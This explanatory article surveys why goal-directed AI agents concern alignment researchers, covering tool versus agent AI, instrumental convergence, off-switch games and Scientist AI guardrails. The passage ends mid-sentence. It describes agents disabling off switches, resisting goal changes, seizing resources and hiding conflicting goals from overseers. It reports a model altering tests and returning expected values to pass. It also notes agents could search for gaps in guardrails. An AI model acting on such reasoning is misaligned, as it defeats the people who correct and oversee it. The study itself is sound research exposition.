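# Why goal-directed AI agents worry alignment researchers

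## What makes an AI system a goal-directed agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful, more common and more economically important. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives people intend, consider agents more dangerous than systems that only answer questions.

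The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of deployed systems, declined to choose among the many definitions, and usage has not converged since. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some writers require an agent to use tools, while others require planning or some control over the order of the steps. That paper applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, which would make every chatbot an agent. Discussing safety requires a narrower sense, in which an agent acts, unlike tool AI, which only returns information for a human to act on or ignore.

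### A route planner and a self-driving car

A route planner on a phone compares the possible ways to the airport and displays the fastest. The driver decides whether to take it. A self-driving car makes the same comparison and then drives to the airport.

The best-known statement of this contrast is in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He described tools and agents as two short lists of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data D. For both the planner and the car, A is a route, P is something like speed of arrival, and D is a map with traffic reports. A tool then summarises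 the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well, whereas an agent executes A.

The planner and the car can therefore be equally good at finding routes. Karnofsky still thought the planner far safer, because it isn't programmed to make P high in the world and so has no reason to trick the driver. He called it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. He also believed that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

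Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought that specifying a safe tool was not much easier than specifying a safe agent, and that an error in a sufficiently advanced system would do similar damage whether it was called a tool or an agent, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, raises a different problem. People follow the directions that route planners give, and when enough drivers do so, the traffic changes. A system that only displays information can therefore have large effects. The human decision between a tool's calculation and its effect protects people from the tool's mistakes, but it gives little protection if drivers stop checking the directions.

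### Acting, autonomy, proactivity and goals

The self-driving car differs from the planner in several ways at once, and much writing about agents runs them together.

Acting means changing something outside the program's own calculations. Power steering acts, because it helps turn a car's wheels, but only while the driver turns the steering wheel, and it has no destination.

Autonomy is how much a system does without human approval. A human *in the loop* approves each action, while a human *on the loop* watches and can intervene. When the human is *out of the loop*, nobody follows the work as it happens.

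A system can run with little human input without having goals. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described building scripts to run in the background with as little human input as possible. A script that copies files to a second disk every night may run unattended for years. If the disk fills up, the script issues the same failing command the next night, because nothing in it represents the aim of having a safe copy. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) class factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making. A system can also pursue a goal with almost no autonomy, like the car that waits for its passenger to confirm every turn as it steers towards the airport.

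Proactivity means starting actions that serve an objective without anyone specifically requesting them. A planner that sends an unrequested reminder to leave for the airport is only slightly proactive, because a fixed rule triggers the message and the planner does nothing more if the traveller ignores it. A self-driving car that stays parked until someone enters an address is not proactive, however independently it drives afterwards. Researchers sometimes use the term differently. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of language models as agents, counts their ability to plan and set goals "when asked" as proactivity. That usage leaves out the part that matters for safety, which is that the system acts without being asked.

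A goal-directed system selects actions for the outcome they bring about, and changes them when an obstacle appears. A self-driving car, for example, looks for another route when a road is closed, while a backup script has no alternative to try when a step fails. A system can be goal-directed without carrying out any actions itself. A chess program that analyses a game selects moves because they lead to a win and recalculates after an unexpected reply, but a person moves the pieces. Karnofsky listed one such program, Rybka, among his examples of software that people can use as a tool.

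Definitions in the literature often combine several of these properties. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which goal-directed behaviour proceeds without direct human intervention, so its definition of autonomy already includes goals. OpenAI researchers proposed a measure called "agenticness", which *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) breaks down into the complexity of the goals and the environment, adaptability, and independent execution. Such a composite may help a buyer compare products, but it is less useful for working out which property to remove to make a system safer.

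### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers build most of today's agents around a large language model, a neural network that processes and produces text. During its first training, the network predicts how passages from an enormous body of writing continue, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of its internal connections to improve its predictions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model at this stage is not goal-directed. The paper defines a system as having a goal when it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A model that only matches the patterns in its data has no such preference. The paper compares it with a program that sorts items into classes. If the program is trained only to fit the data, it favours no class, but if its developers give one class twice the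 weight of another, they have built in a preference.

Further training gives the language model preferences of this sort. Developers first train it to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The score may come from people who rate answers or from an automatic check. On a programming task, the model writes code, other software runs tests on it, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass. The model's output now depends on what succeeds as well as on what a human writer would probably have put next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

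The last ingredient is ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. As Casper and colleagues describe it, scaffolding supports planning, memory and the use of tools such as web browsers and databases. Suppose that a user asks for a way to reach the airport by nine. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The software gives the model the request and a list of the tools it may use. These permissions are part of the agent's authorised scope, the actions and systems that it may use for the task.
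2. The model produces a request to look up the trains.
3. The software runs the search and adds the result, a cancelled train, to the model's input.
4. The model produces a new request, this time to book a taxi, and the software carries it out.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit.

The loop lets the system respond to the cancelled train. It also means nobody has written the steps in advance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that traditional programs follow their instructions predictably, whereas language-model agents are more like humans than computers in that respect.

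The extra training makes better agents, but a loop can produce some agency without it. If someone writes a goal into the input of a model that has learned only to predict text, the model will produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written, and software can execute the result. Gwern thought the idea of an agent emerging inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only on prediction, could imitate agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their proposed non-agentic system. A user could keep asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, execute each answer, and report what happened. In Karnofsky's terms, that user has replaced the instruction to display with an instruction to execute. Whether a system is a tool or an agent thus depends partly on software outside the model, which the model's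 developer may not have written.

### Degrees of agency

Since systems can have more or less of each property, Chan and colleagues do not draw a line between agents and everything else. They name four features that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it without concrete instructions on how to do so.
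- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

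The route planner already needs only a destination and looks ahead to the end of the journey. The self-driving car adds directness of impact, the feature that Chan and colleagues consider closest to autonomy. They give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and compiles the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. Delegating this work saves labour, but it also means the researcher no longer chooses which papers count as relevant.

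A system has their third feature if it acts *as if* it had an objective, whatever goes on inside it. This makes the feature easier to observe but leaves open how the system would behave in untested circumstances. Casper and colleagues were still able to use the four features to select 67 systems available by the end of 2024, including only those with meaningfully more agency than the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. They also point out that a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for example by deploying malicious code, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. Chan and colleagues hold that people remain responsible in both cases, and compare developers to employers who are liable for negligent hiring.

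Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system would need three properties to cause a loss of control, a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Each property is a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of actions open to the system. Goal-directedness is the preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. They claim that removing any one of the three would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A route planner, for example, has few affordances. A self-driving car can steer and has a destination, but it is competent only at driving.

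Affordances are easy to underestimate. Even on an isolated computer, a system can influence the operators who read its output. Bengio and colleagues note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, which suggests that a system with internet access could do a great deal.

No experiment has tested the claim that all three properties are necessary, so it rests on argument. It also does not cover every way of losing control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or resists oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions until they can no longer supervise them. Passive loss of control can happen even if the system has no goal. The paper also distinguishes control from alignment. A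 misaligned system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended, but sufficient safeguards might still keep it under control.

### The argument in outline

The worry about agents rests on three premises:

1. Agents change the world towards their objectives. If a capable agent is misaligned, it will work towards something that nobody intended, and it may pursue instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, because they help with almost any objective.
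2. Researchers cannot yet tell reliably what a capable agent will do, and some of the possible harms are irreversible. They should therefore plan for the worst case, which means choosing safeguards that would hold if the system were as dangerous as the evidence allows.
3. Economic demand favours agents that work without continuous human supervision. In Gwern's version, people do not want good advice about the route; they want to be at their destination.

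Supporters of non-agentic AI, including Bengio and colleagues, accept that goal-directed agents are dangerous but argue that society can gain most of the benefits of AI without building general-purpose agents, since a system that only explains and predicts could provide many of them. Sceptics dispute the danger because they doubt that greater intelligence brings lasting, far-reaching goals that would put a machine in conflict with people.

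## Why a system that steers towards outcomes is harder to make safe

A goal-directed agent predicts the outcome of each available action, ranks those outcomes against its objective and takes the action whose outcome ranks highest. It then observes the result and, if the result falls short, repeats these steps from the new situation. This persistence makes agents useful, but it worries researchers because an agent can pursue a mistaken objective just as effectively.

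### How correction protects a mistake

Suppose a traveller is flying from a city's north airport, but the navigation system has the south airport as its destination. A route planner displays a route south, and the traveller spots the error on the screen or at the first road sign and turns round. A self-driving car with the same wrong destination drives south, and if a road is blocked, it finds another way south. If the car ranks outcomes purely by distance to the south airport, it will also steer back when the traveller turns the wheel north, because nothing in its objective distinguishes the passenger from a roadblock.

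Existing self-driving cars let the driver take over and could do little to stop this. Researchers worry about systems that can foresee such an intervention and have ways to prevent it. Most mistakes do limited damage because something eventually blocks them, such as a sceptical reader or a locked door. This protection is weaker against an agent that corrects its course, because the agent tries again after each obstacle.

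In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares a nuclear accident with an AI agent whose objective conflicts with what people want. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to escape the clean-up. The agent could work against the people containing it, and might be more intelligent than they are. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they spread well, but they cannot plan.

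Rules and barriers may not help much against a capable agent. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture on what he called the basic drives of AI, Steve Omohundro (2009) considered designers who block a system's access to its own code to stop it from rewriting itself. He argued that if rewriting the code would serve the system's goal, the system will treat the barrier as another problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computation.

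In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued against relying on a highly intelligent system to notice that its objective is foolish and drop it. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of this skill could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, including calculating the decimals of pi forever. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a brilliant machine with a pointless goal, though Bostrom thought a simple goal of this kind would probably be easier to build in than human values.

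### Deriving instrumental goals

An agent can have a reason to resist its operators even if its task has nothing to do with them. Suppose that, on its own scale, an agent scores 100 for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off first, which has a 10% chance of happening. Disabling the switch would take 2 points off its score but remove that risk, raising its expected score from 90 to 98.

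- Leaving the switch alone yields 0.9 × 100 = 90.
- Disabling the switch yields 100 − 2 = 98.

An agent that ranks actions only by expected value disables its off switch. The calculation does not depend on the task, and it involves no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes the same point about a chess machine, which should try to stay on because it plays no chess when it is off.

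Disabling the switch raises the agent's expected score only when the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the value of the task, exceeds the points lost by disabling it. If the chance were 1%, leaving the switch alone would yield 99, and the agent would have no reason to touch it. Designers could also subtract 10 from the agent's score for interfering with the switch, which would reduce the score for disabling it to 88. But the penalty would have to cover every other way of avoiding a shutdown, such as copying the program to another machine or persuading the operator that all is well.

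Bostrom generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals increase the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides self-preservation, he listed better reasoning, better technology, more resources and the protection of the agent's current goals.

As with the switch, a simple calculation shows why an agent might acquire resources. Suppose completing its task is worth 100, and the agent has an 80% chance of success with one computer and a 95% chance if it takes over a second. Even with a penalty of 5 for taking over the second computer, doing so raises the expected value from 80 to 90. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would benefit from having money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

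An agent's tendency to protect its goals matters most for safety, because it can interfere with the usual remedy for a faulty program, which is to change it. If engineers find that a chess machine should have been playing draughts, they will want to change its goal. But the machine ranks possible futures by its present goal, and a future in which it plays draughts contains very little chess, so it has a reason to avoid the change. Bostrom considered goal protection in a sense more fundamental than survival for software, because software can move between machines and make exact copies of itself.

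An agent with a modest goal will not necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom imagined an agent told to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny probability that it miscounted or that one clip is defective, and each further check reduces that probability a little. If checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected value, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources to do so.

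Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent weaker than the people around it has reason to hide a goal that conflicts with theirs, since revealing it would invite a shutdown. The agent might cooperate for as long as it needs human labour or protection. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this cooperation would last, because bargains tend to hold only while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict.

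Bostrom qualified his argument in ways that summaries often omit. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It may find that extra resources aren't worth what it takes to get them, or face rivals of similar power. Even where the thesis applies, it predicts the kind of thing an agent will seek, not the actions it will take. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim about power but thought that it might predict little unless we know an agent's final goals. Sceptics add that something can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops this objection at length.

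### An agent that has reason to keep its off switch

The agent in the switch example was certain that its task was worth 100. It also treated a shutdown as bad luck, like a power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes both assumptions. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, it can propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off, or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

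Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +100 to the human with probability 0.6 and −200 with probability 0.4.

- Acting regardless yields 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.
- Deferring to a human who allows the good case and blocks the bad one yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

Deferring is also better than switching itself off. The robot keeps its off switch because the human's decision gives it useful information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a perfectly rational human. The gain from deferring, compared with the robot's next best choice, is the smaller of the expected benefit in the good cases (here 60) and the expected harm in the bad cases (here 80). Neither can be negative, so deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability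 to both kinds of case.

The conclusion depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement. The table keeps the same payoffs but varies the robot's confidence, and adds a human who blocks one in ten good actions and allows one in ten bad ones.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act regardless | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
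| 60% | −20 | 60 | 46 |
| 90% | 70 | 90 | 79 |
| 99% | 97 | 99 | 88.9 |

A robot that is 99% confident that its action is right does better by bypassing a fallible human judge. If its confidence is justified, this may even be what the human would want. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is equally confident and wrong about what people value is dangerous, because the same calculation will lead it to bypass the human too.

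A flat error rate is a harsher assumption than the one in *The Off-Switch Game*, where people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. But there too, the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain and the human becomes less reliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same weakness using different mathematics.

A robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a sensible action to propose, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more quickly when it had more actions to choose from. They also noted that their model assumes the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. Obedience is also not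 always best for the person giving the orders. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues in which an agent that acts on a fallible human's underlying preferences can outperform one that follows instructions literally.

The robot may also know things the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly rational human may then lose the final say. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

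If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even though the assistant wants exactly what the human wants, it still bypasses the human half the time under the best joint policy. Telling the human everything the assistant knows would solve the problem, because the human could then make every decision. But partial remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, made the assistant defer less often.

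All these models assume an agent that is trying to serve the human. They show that such an agent can have good reason to accept correction, so not every goal-directed system must resist being switched off. None of them includes a method for building such an agent.

### How training could produce an unintended objective

A modern agent acquires its objective through training. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways in which that objective can differ from what the developers intended.

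Goal misspecification occurs when the reward itself fails to capture what people want. For example, the automatic tests that score a model's code during training can pass even if the code does not work. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values a test expected without solving the problem. It also altered tests to match its code. Some users complained that it hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic's engineers nor its customers had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the available training methods reward any cheating that escapes notice. The episode is good evidence that a flawed score can shape what a model does, but much weaker evidence that the model has a lasting goal it would pursue outside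 the programming task.

A more careful specification would help, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete one. They compare the problem to drafting tax law, where legislators cannot list every unacceptable scheme in advance and a company with enough lawyers will find one they missed. Similarly, a more capable agent searches more thoroughly for gaps in its specification.

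Goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the reward is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. Collecting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random would have separated the two goals, but the designers would have needed to notice the coincidence, and training for the real world contains far more coincidences than a video game.

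The agent in that game still ran and jumped to the end of the level as skilfully as before its goal went wrong, and an observer who never moved the coin would not have noticed a problem. Passing a safety test gives only limited reassurance about a system that steers towards outcomes, because the test shows only that the agent's goal and the intended goal lead to the same behaviour in the situations tested.

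An agent might also come to pursue the score itself. Omohundro described a chess robot whose goal is to maximise an internal counter of games won. The robot can increase the counter without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of events in the world, but Bengio and colleagues are less confident. An agent that gained control of its own reward would have reason to stop anyone from taking that control back, which would give it another reason to preserve itself.

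Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems unintended goals and also to make them more agent-like. Long, difficult tasks require initiative, so training a system to succeed at them strengthens its initiative, whether or not developers would prefer a docile tool. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that training in open-ended environments would favour agents that think ahead. But he regards agency as a set of abilities that training has to select for, and he can imagine that a system trained mainly to answer questions could surpass human knowledge without acquiring those abilities.

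### What dangerous power-seeking requires

An agent with the wrong goal will not necessarily try to gain power over people. Ngo argues that it would need goals on a large enough scale to benefit from power, and would have to pursue that power even when doing so led to extreme outcomes. He breaks this kind of agency down into six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

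- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices take account of effects that are distant in space and time.
- *Coherence*: its parts work together on the plan it has judged best.
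- *Flexibility*: it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

A system may score highly on some of these and low on others. One that has learned physics from abstract data could be brilliant yet have no representation of itself. The content of the goal also matters. A highly agentic system whose goal is to remain subordinate to people might never seek influence over them. Ngo considers scale crucial for systems that act in the world. Developers train agents on fairly small tasks, which gives no direct reason for global ambitions, but Ngo worries that goals may grow as an agent applies familiar concepts to new situations. Humans evolved in small groups, and some now plan for future centuries. The comparison is suggestive, but Ngo notes that evolution also gave people a direct drive for power, so human ambition is an uncertain guide to machines.

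In a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sorts the requirements into three groups. The *agency prerequisites* are that the AI can make plans, that its plans drive its behaviour, that it carries them through, and that the plans it considers include seizing power. The *motivation prerequisites* are that it cares at least somewhat about outcomes, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but would not have time. The *incentive prerequisites* are that the AI, taking everything into account, prefers seizing power to its best alternative.

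Carlsmith expects that developers will, by default, build systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites or come close. Companies want systems that can carry out a week-long project or help a business grow over five years, and that work requires planning and concern for results. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, though such systems could arise by accident.

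He is least certain about the incentives. Even if power would be useful to an AI, it might have other motives that weigh against seizing it. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and then live on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, objects to the dishonesty and fears being caught.

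To see how these factors combine, suppose she values her present life at 40, a successful theft at 100 and a failed one at −100, and subtracts 20 either way because stealing is dishonest. With even odds, the theft is worth 50 − 50 − 20 = −20, which is less than 40, so she doesn't steal. If she were 99% sure of success, it would be worth 99 − 1 − 20 = 78, and she would steal, even though her greed and scruples hadn't changed.

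According to Carlsmith, much of the classic literature assumes odds like the second set. It describes a superintelligence so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over the world by many different routes. Such an AI would have little risk of failure, and it could probably find a route that avoids anything it objects to doing. Even a slight advantage from having power might then be enough reason to take over. Tarsney similarly concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

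Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would be in that position if progress were very fast. Other AI systems, only somewhat weaker, would already exist and could help to guard against it. But these guards might be agents too, and several agents could cooperate against people or abandon their instructions separately. He therefore thinks it will be much harder to avoid a broader condition in which humanity's safety depends on AIs either lacking the opportunity to seize power or choosing not to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called subjective and highly unstable. He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

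Developers can also use the prerequisites to decide where to intervene. Societies prevent theft partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it difficult, and Carlsmith expects AI safety to need a similar mixture of shaping agents' goals and restricting what they can do. Developers could also leave out one of the prerequisites. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that do not plan coherently, do not aim for results in the world, or look only a short way ahead.

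## Proposals to build capable AI without agency

Researchers who accept the argument about goal-directed agents can still hope to keep most of AI's benefits by leaving out some part of agency. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to do this. Developers can confine a system's knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, or let it plan only a short way ahead. They can also have a second system check what an agent proposes, or build a system that only explains and predicts.

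### Tools, services and designs without goals

Karnofsky expected general AI to be a tool by default, working like a map program. He hoped that tool AI would avoid the dangers of agents, and thought that a capable enough tool could also help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence could take the form of a comprehensive set of AI services. One service might plan a route and another book the ticket, each stopping once it delivers its result. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises his conclusion as a forecast that narrow tools will win economically even though agency has benefits. But something has to decide which service to call next. The services remain tools if a person makes that choice, but together they become an agent if a language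 model makes it in a loop like the one that booked the taxi. Today's agents already work partly this way, with a goal-directed model calling ordinary search engines and databases.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether a highly intelligent system needs goals at all. Much of the literature assumes that it would maximise the expected value of some objective, because anything with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the taxi and the taxi to the train will pay a little for each swap and end up with their original ticket and less money. Shah pointed out that this reasoning applies to systems that already have preferences, and does not show that every intelligent system must have them. A program that proves or disproves statements from a database has no preferences, although a user could make the combined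 system goal-directed by asking the program which action would maximise some quantity and then taking that action.

Shah expected economic pressure to favour goal-directed systems and did not claim to know how to build the alternatives. He thought they were worth looking for because the problems with goal-directed designs were so well documented. One critic, who was equally pessimistic about both approaches, argued that a system directed by real people inherits their mistakes, while an agent could in principle aim at what wiser people would want. Shah replied that an agent's goal also has to come from people.

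### Limiting how much control people hand over

Other researchers would keep agents but restrict their autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) divide systems into five levels by how much of a program's operation the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The whole program |
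| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Which tools are available |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Nothing |

The researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms by the value at stake, such as accuracy or safety, and considered how each changes across levels of autonomy. At the tool-call level, an inaccurate model may pick the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, that error feeds into the next step and grows, and in a fully autonomous agent nothing limits the result. Some benefits also grow, since a more autonomous assistant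 needs less guidance, but Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people rise with each transfer of control and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

Their conclusion rests on reasoning about how errors spread, not on accident rates at each level. The boundary they propose is also less sharp than it looks in the table. They define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". Programming agents such as Claude Code already write and run new code, so whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on how well its constraints hold. The scale measures autonomy rather than goals, so a misaligned agent at a lower level would still have the wrong objective, but fewer ways to act on it.

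### How a Scientist AI would reach an answer

Scientist AI is the most developed plan for removing goals altogether. As Bengio and colleagues described it in 2025, it combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact design, in which a network called the Predictor supplies the probabilities and another component called the Explainer suggests the theories.

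Suppose a self-driving car plans to take a flooded road to reach the airport on time, and someone asks the Scientist AI how likely a serious accident is. The evidence includes a river gauge reading and a driver's post that the road is fine. The system stores the reading as an observation. For the post, it stores the fact that a driver made this claim at a certain time, but treats the claim itself as a hypothesis, because the driver may have seen that the water was shallow or may have been guessing. Bengio and colleagues want the system to explain what people write rather than imitate it, because they think imitation could also pass on human drives such as self-preservation.

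The Explainer then suggests theories that bear on the question, here that the water is shallow or that it is deep. The Predictor estimates how likely each is, given the evidence, and how likely an accident would be if it were true. Suppose it gives shallow water a probability of 95%, with a 0.1% chance of an accident, and deep water 5%, with a 40% chance. The overall probability is the weighted average:

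0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

The unlikely theory contributes nearly all of the risk, so a system that considered only the most likely explanation would have missed it. The Predictor can also answer directly, without going through the theories. That answer should also be 2.1%, and training penalises the Predictor when its probabilities conflict. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and all the data. Because there is only one correct posterior, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it, making it more accurate and safer.

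Training must also isolate the Predictor from the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. A system rewarded when its election forecasts came true could learn to issue forecasts that swing the vote. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data. Its developers could not use what happened after people read its answers to reward it or to choose between versions, though they could record those events as ordinary data for a later training run. A commercial developer might find consequence invariance hard to maintain, because companies normally keep the versions that customers like.

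The system may still predict what its own answers would cause. The 2025 proposal is to ask some questions as if the Scientist AI did not exist, which removes self-fulfilling forecasts. The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as another event whose effects the system must estimate. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code that people can inspect selects one.

### A guardrail decision

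A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the car from taking the flooded road, where the estimated probability of harm is 2.1%, and the car takes a longer route. If a new gauge reading then lowers the probability of deep water from 5% to 0.5%, the estimate falls to 0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.4, or about 0.3%, and the guardrail lets the car through.

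The 2026 design compares the risk of the action with the risk of doing nothing, because refusing can be risky too. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Suppose the longer road carries a 0.2% risk. The log-odds of harm on the flooded road are then higher by 2.37 before the new reading and by 0.40 afterwards. A limit of 0.69 would let the odds of harm double at most, so the guardrail would again block the first request and allow the second.

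These decisions depend heavily on the estimates. If the Predictor had wrongly given deep water an initial probability of 0.5%, the risk would have been 0.3%, and the car would have driven into the flood under either rule. Limiting the risk of each action also does little to limit the total risk of a long series of them. An agent that takes 100 independent actions, each with a 0.9% chance of harm, stays under a 1% limit every time but has about a 60% chance of causing harm at least once.

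Someone must also specify which harms the guardrail checks for, and that list can have gaps, just as the specification of an agent's goal can. A capable agent might find a harmful plan that the list does not cover. Even so, a guardrail that misses one kind of harm is probably less dangerous than an agent that searches for the gap, because the guardrail has no goal that the gap would advance.

### The argument that a Predictor will not scheme

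A Predictor could undermine its own guardrail by underestimating risk. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded use would make a specified harm too likely, and they consider only harms that require very large errors or errors on many related questions. They then prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

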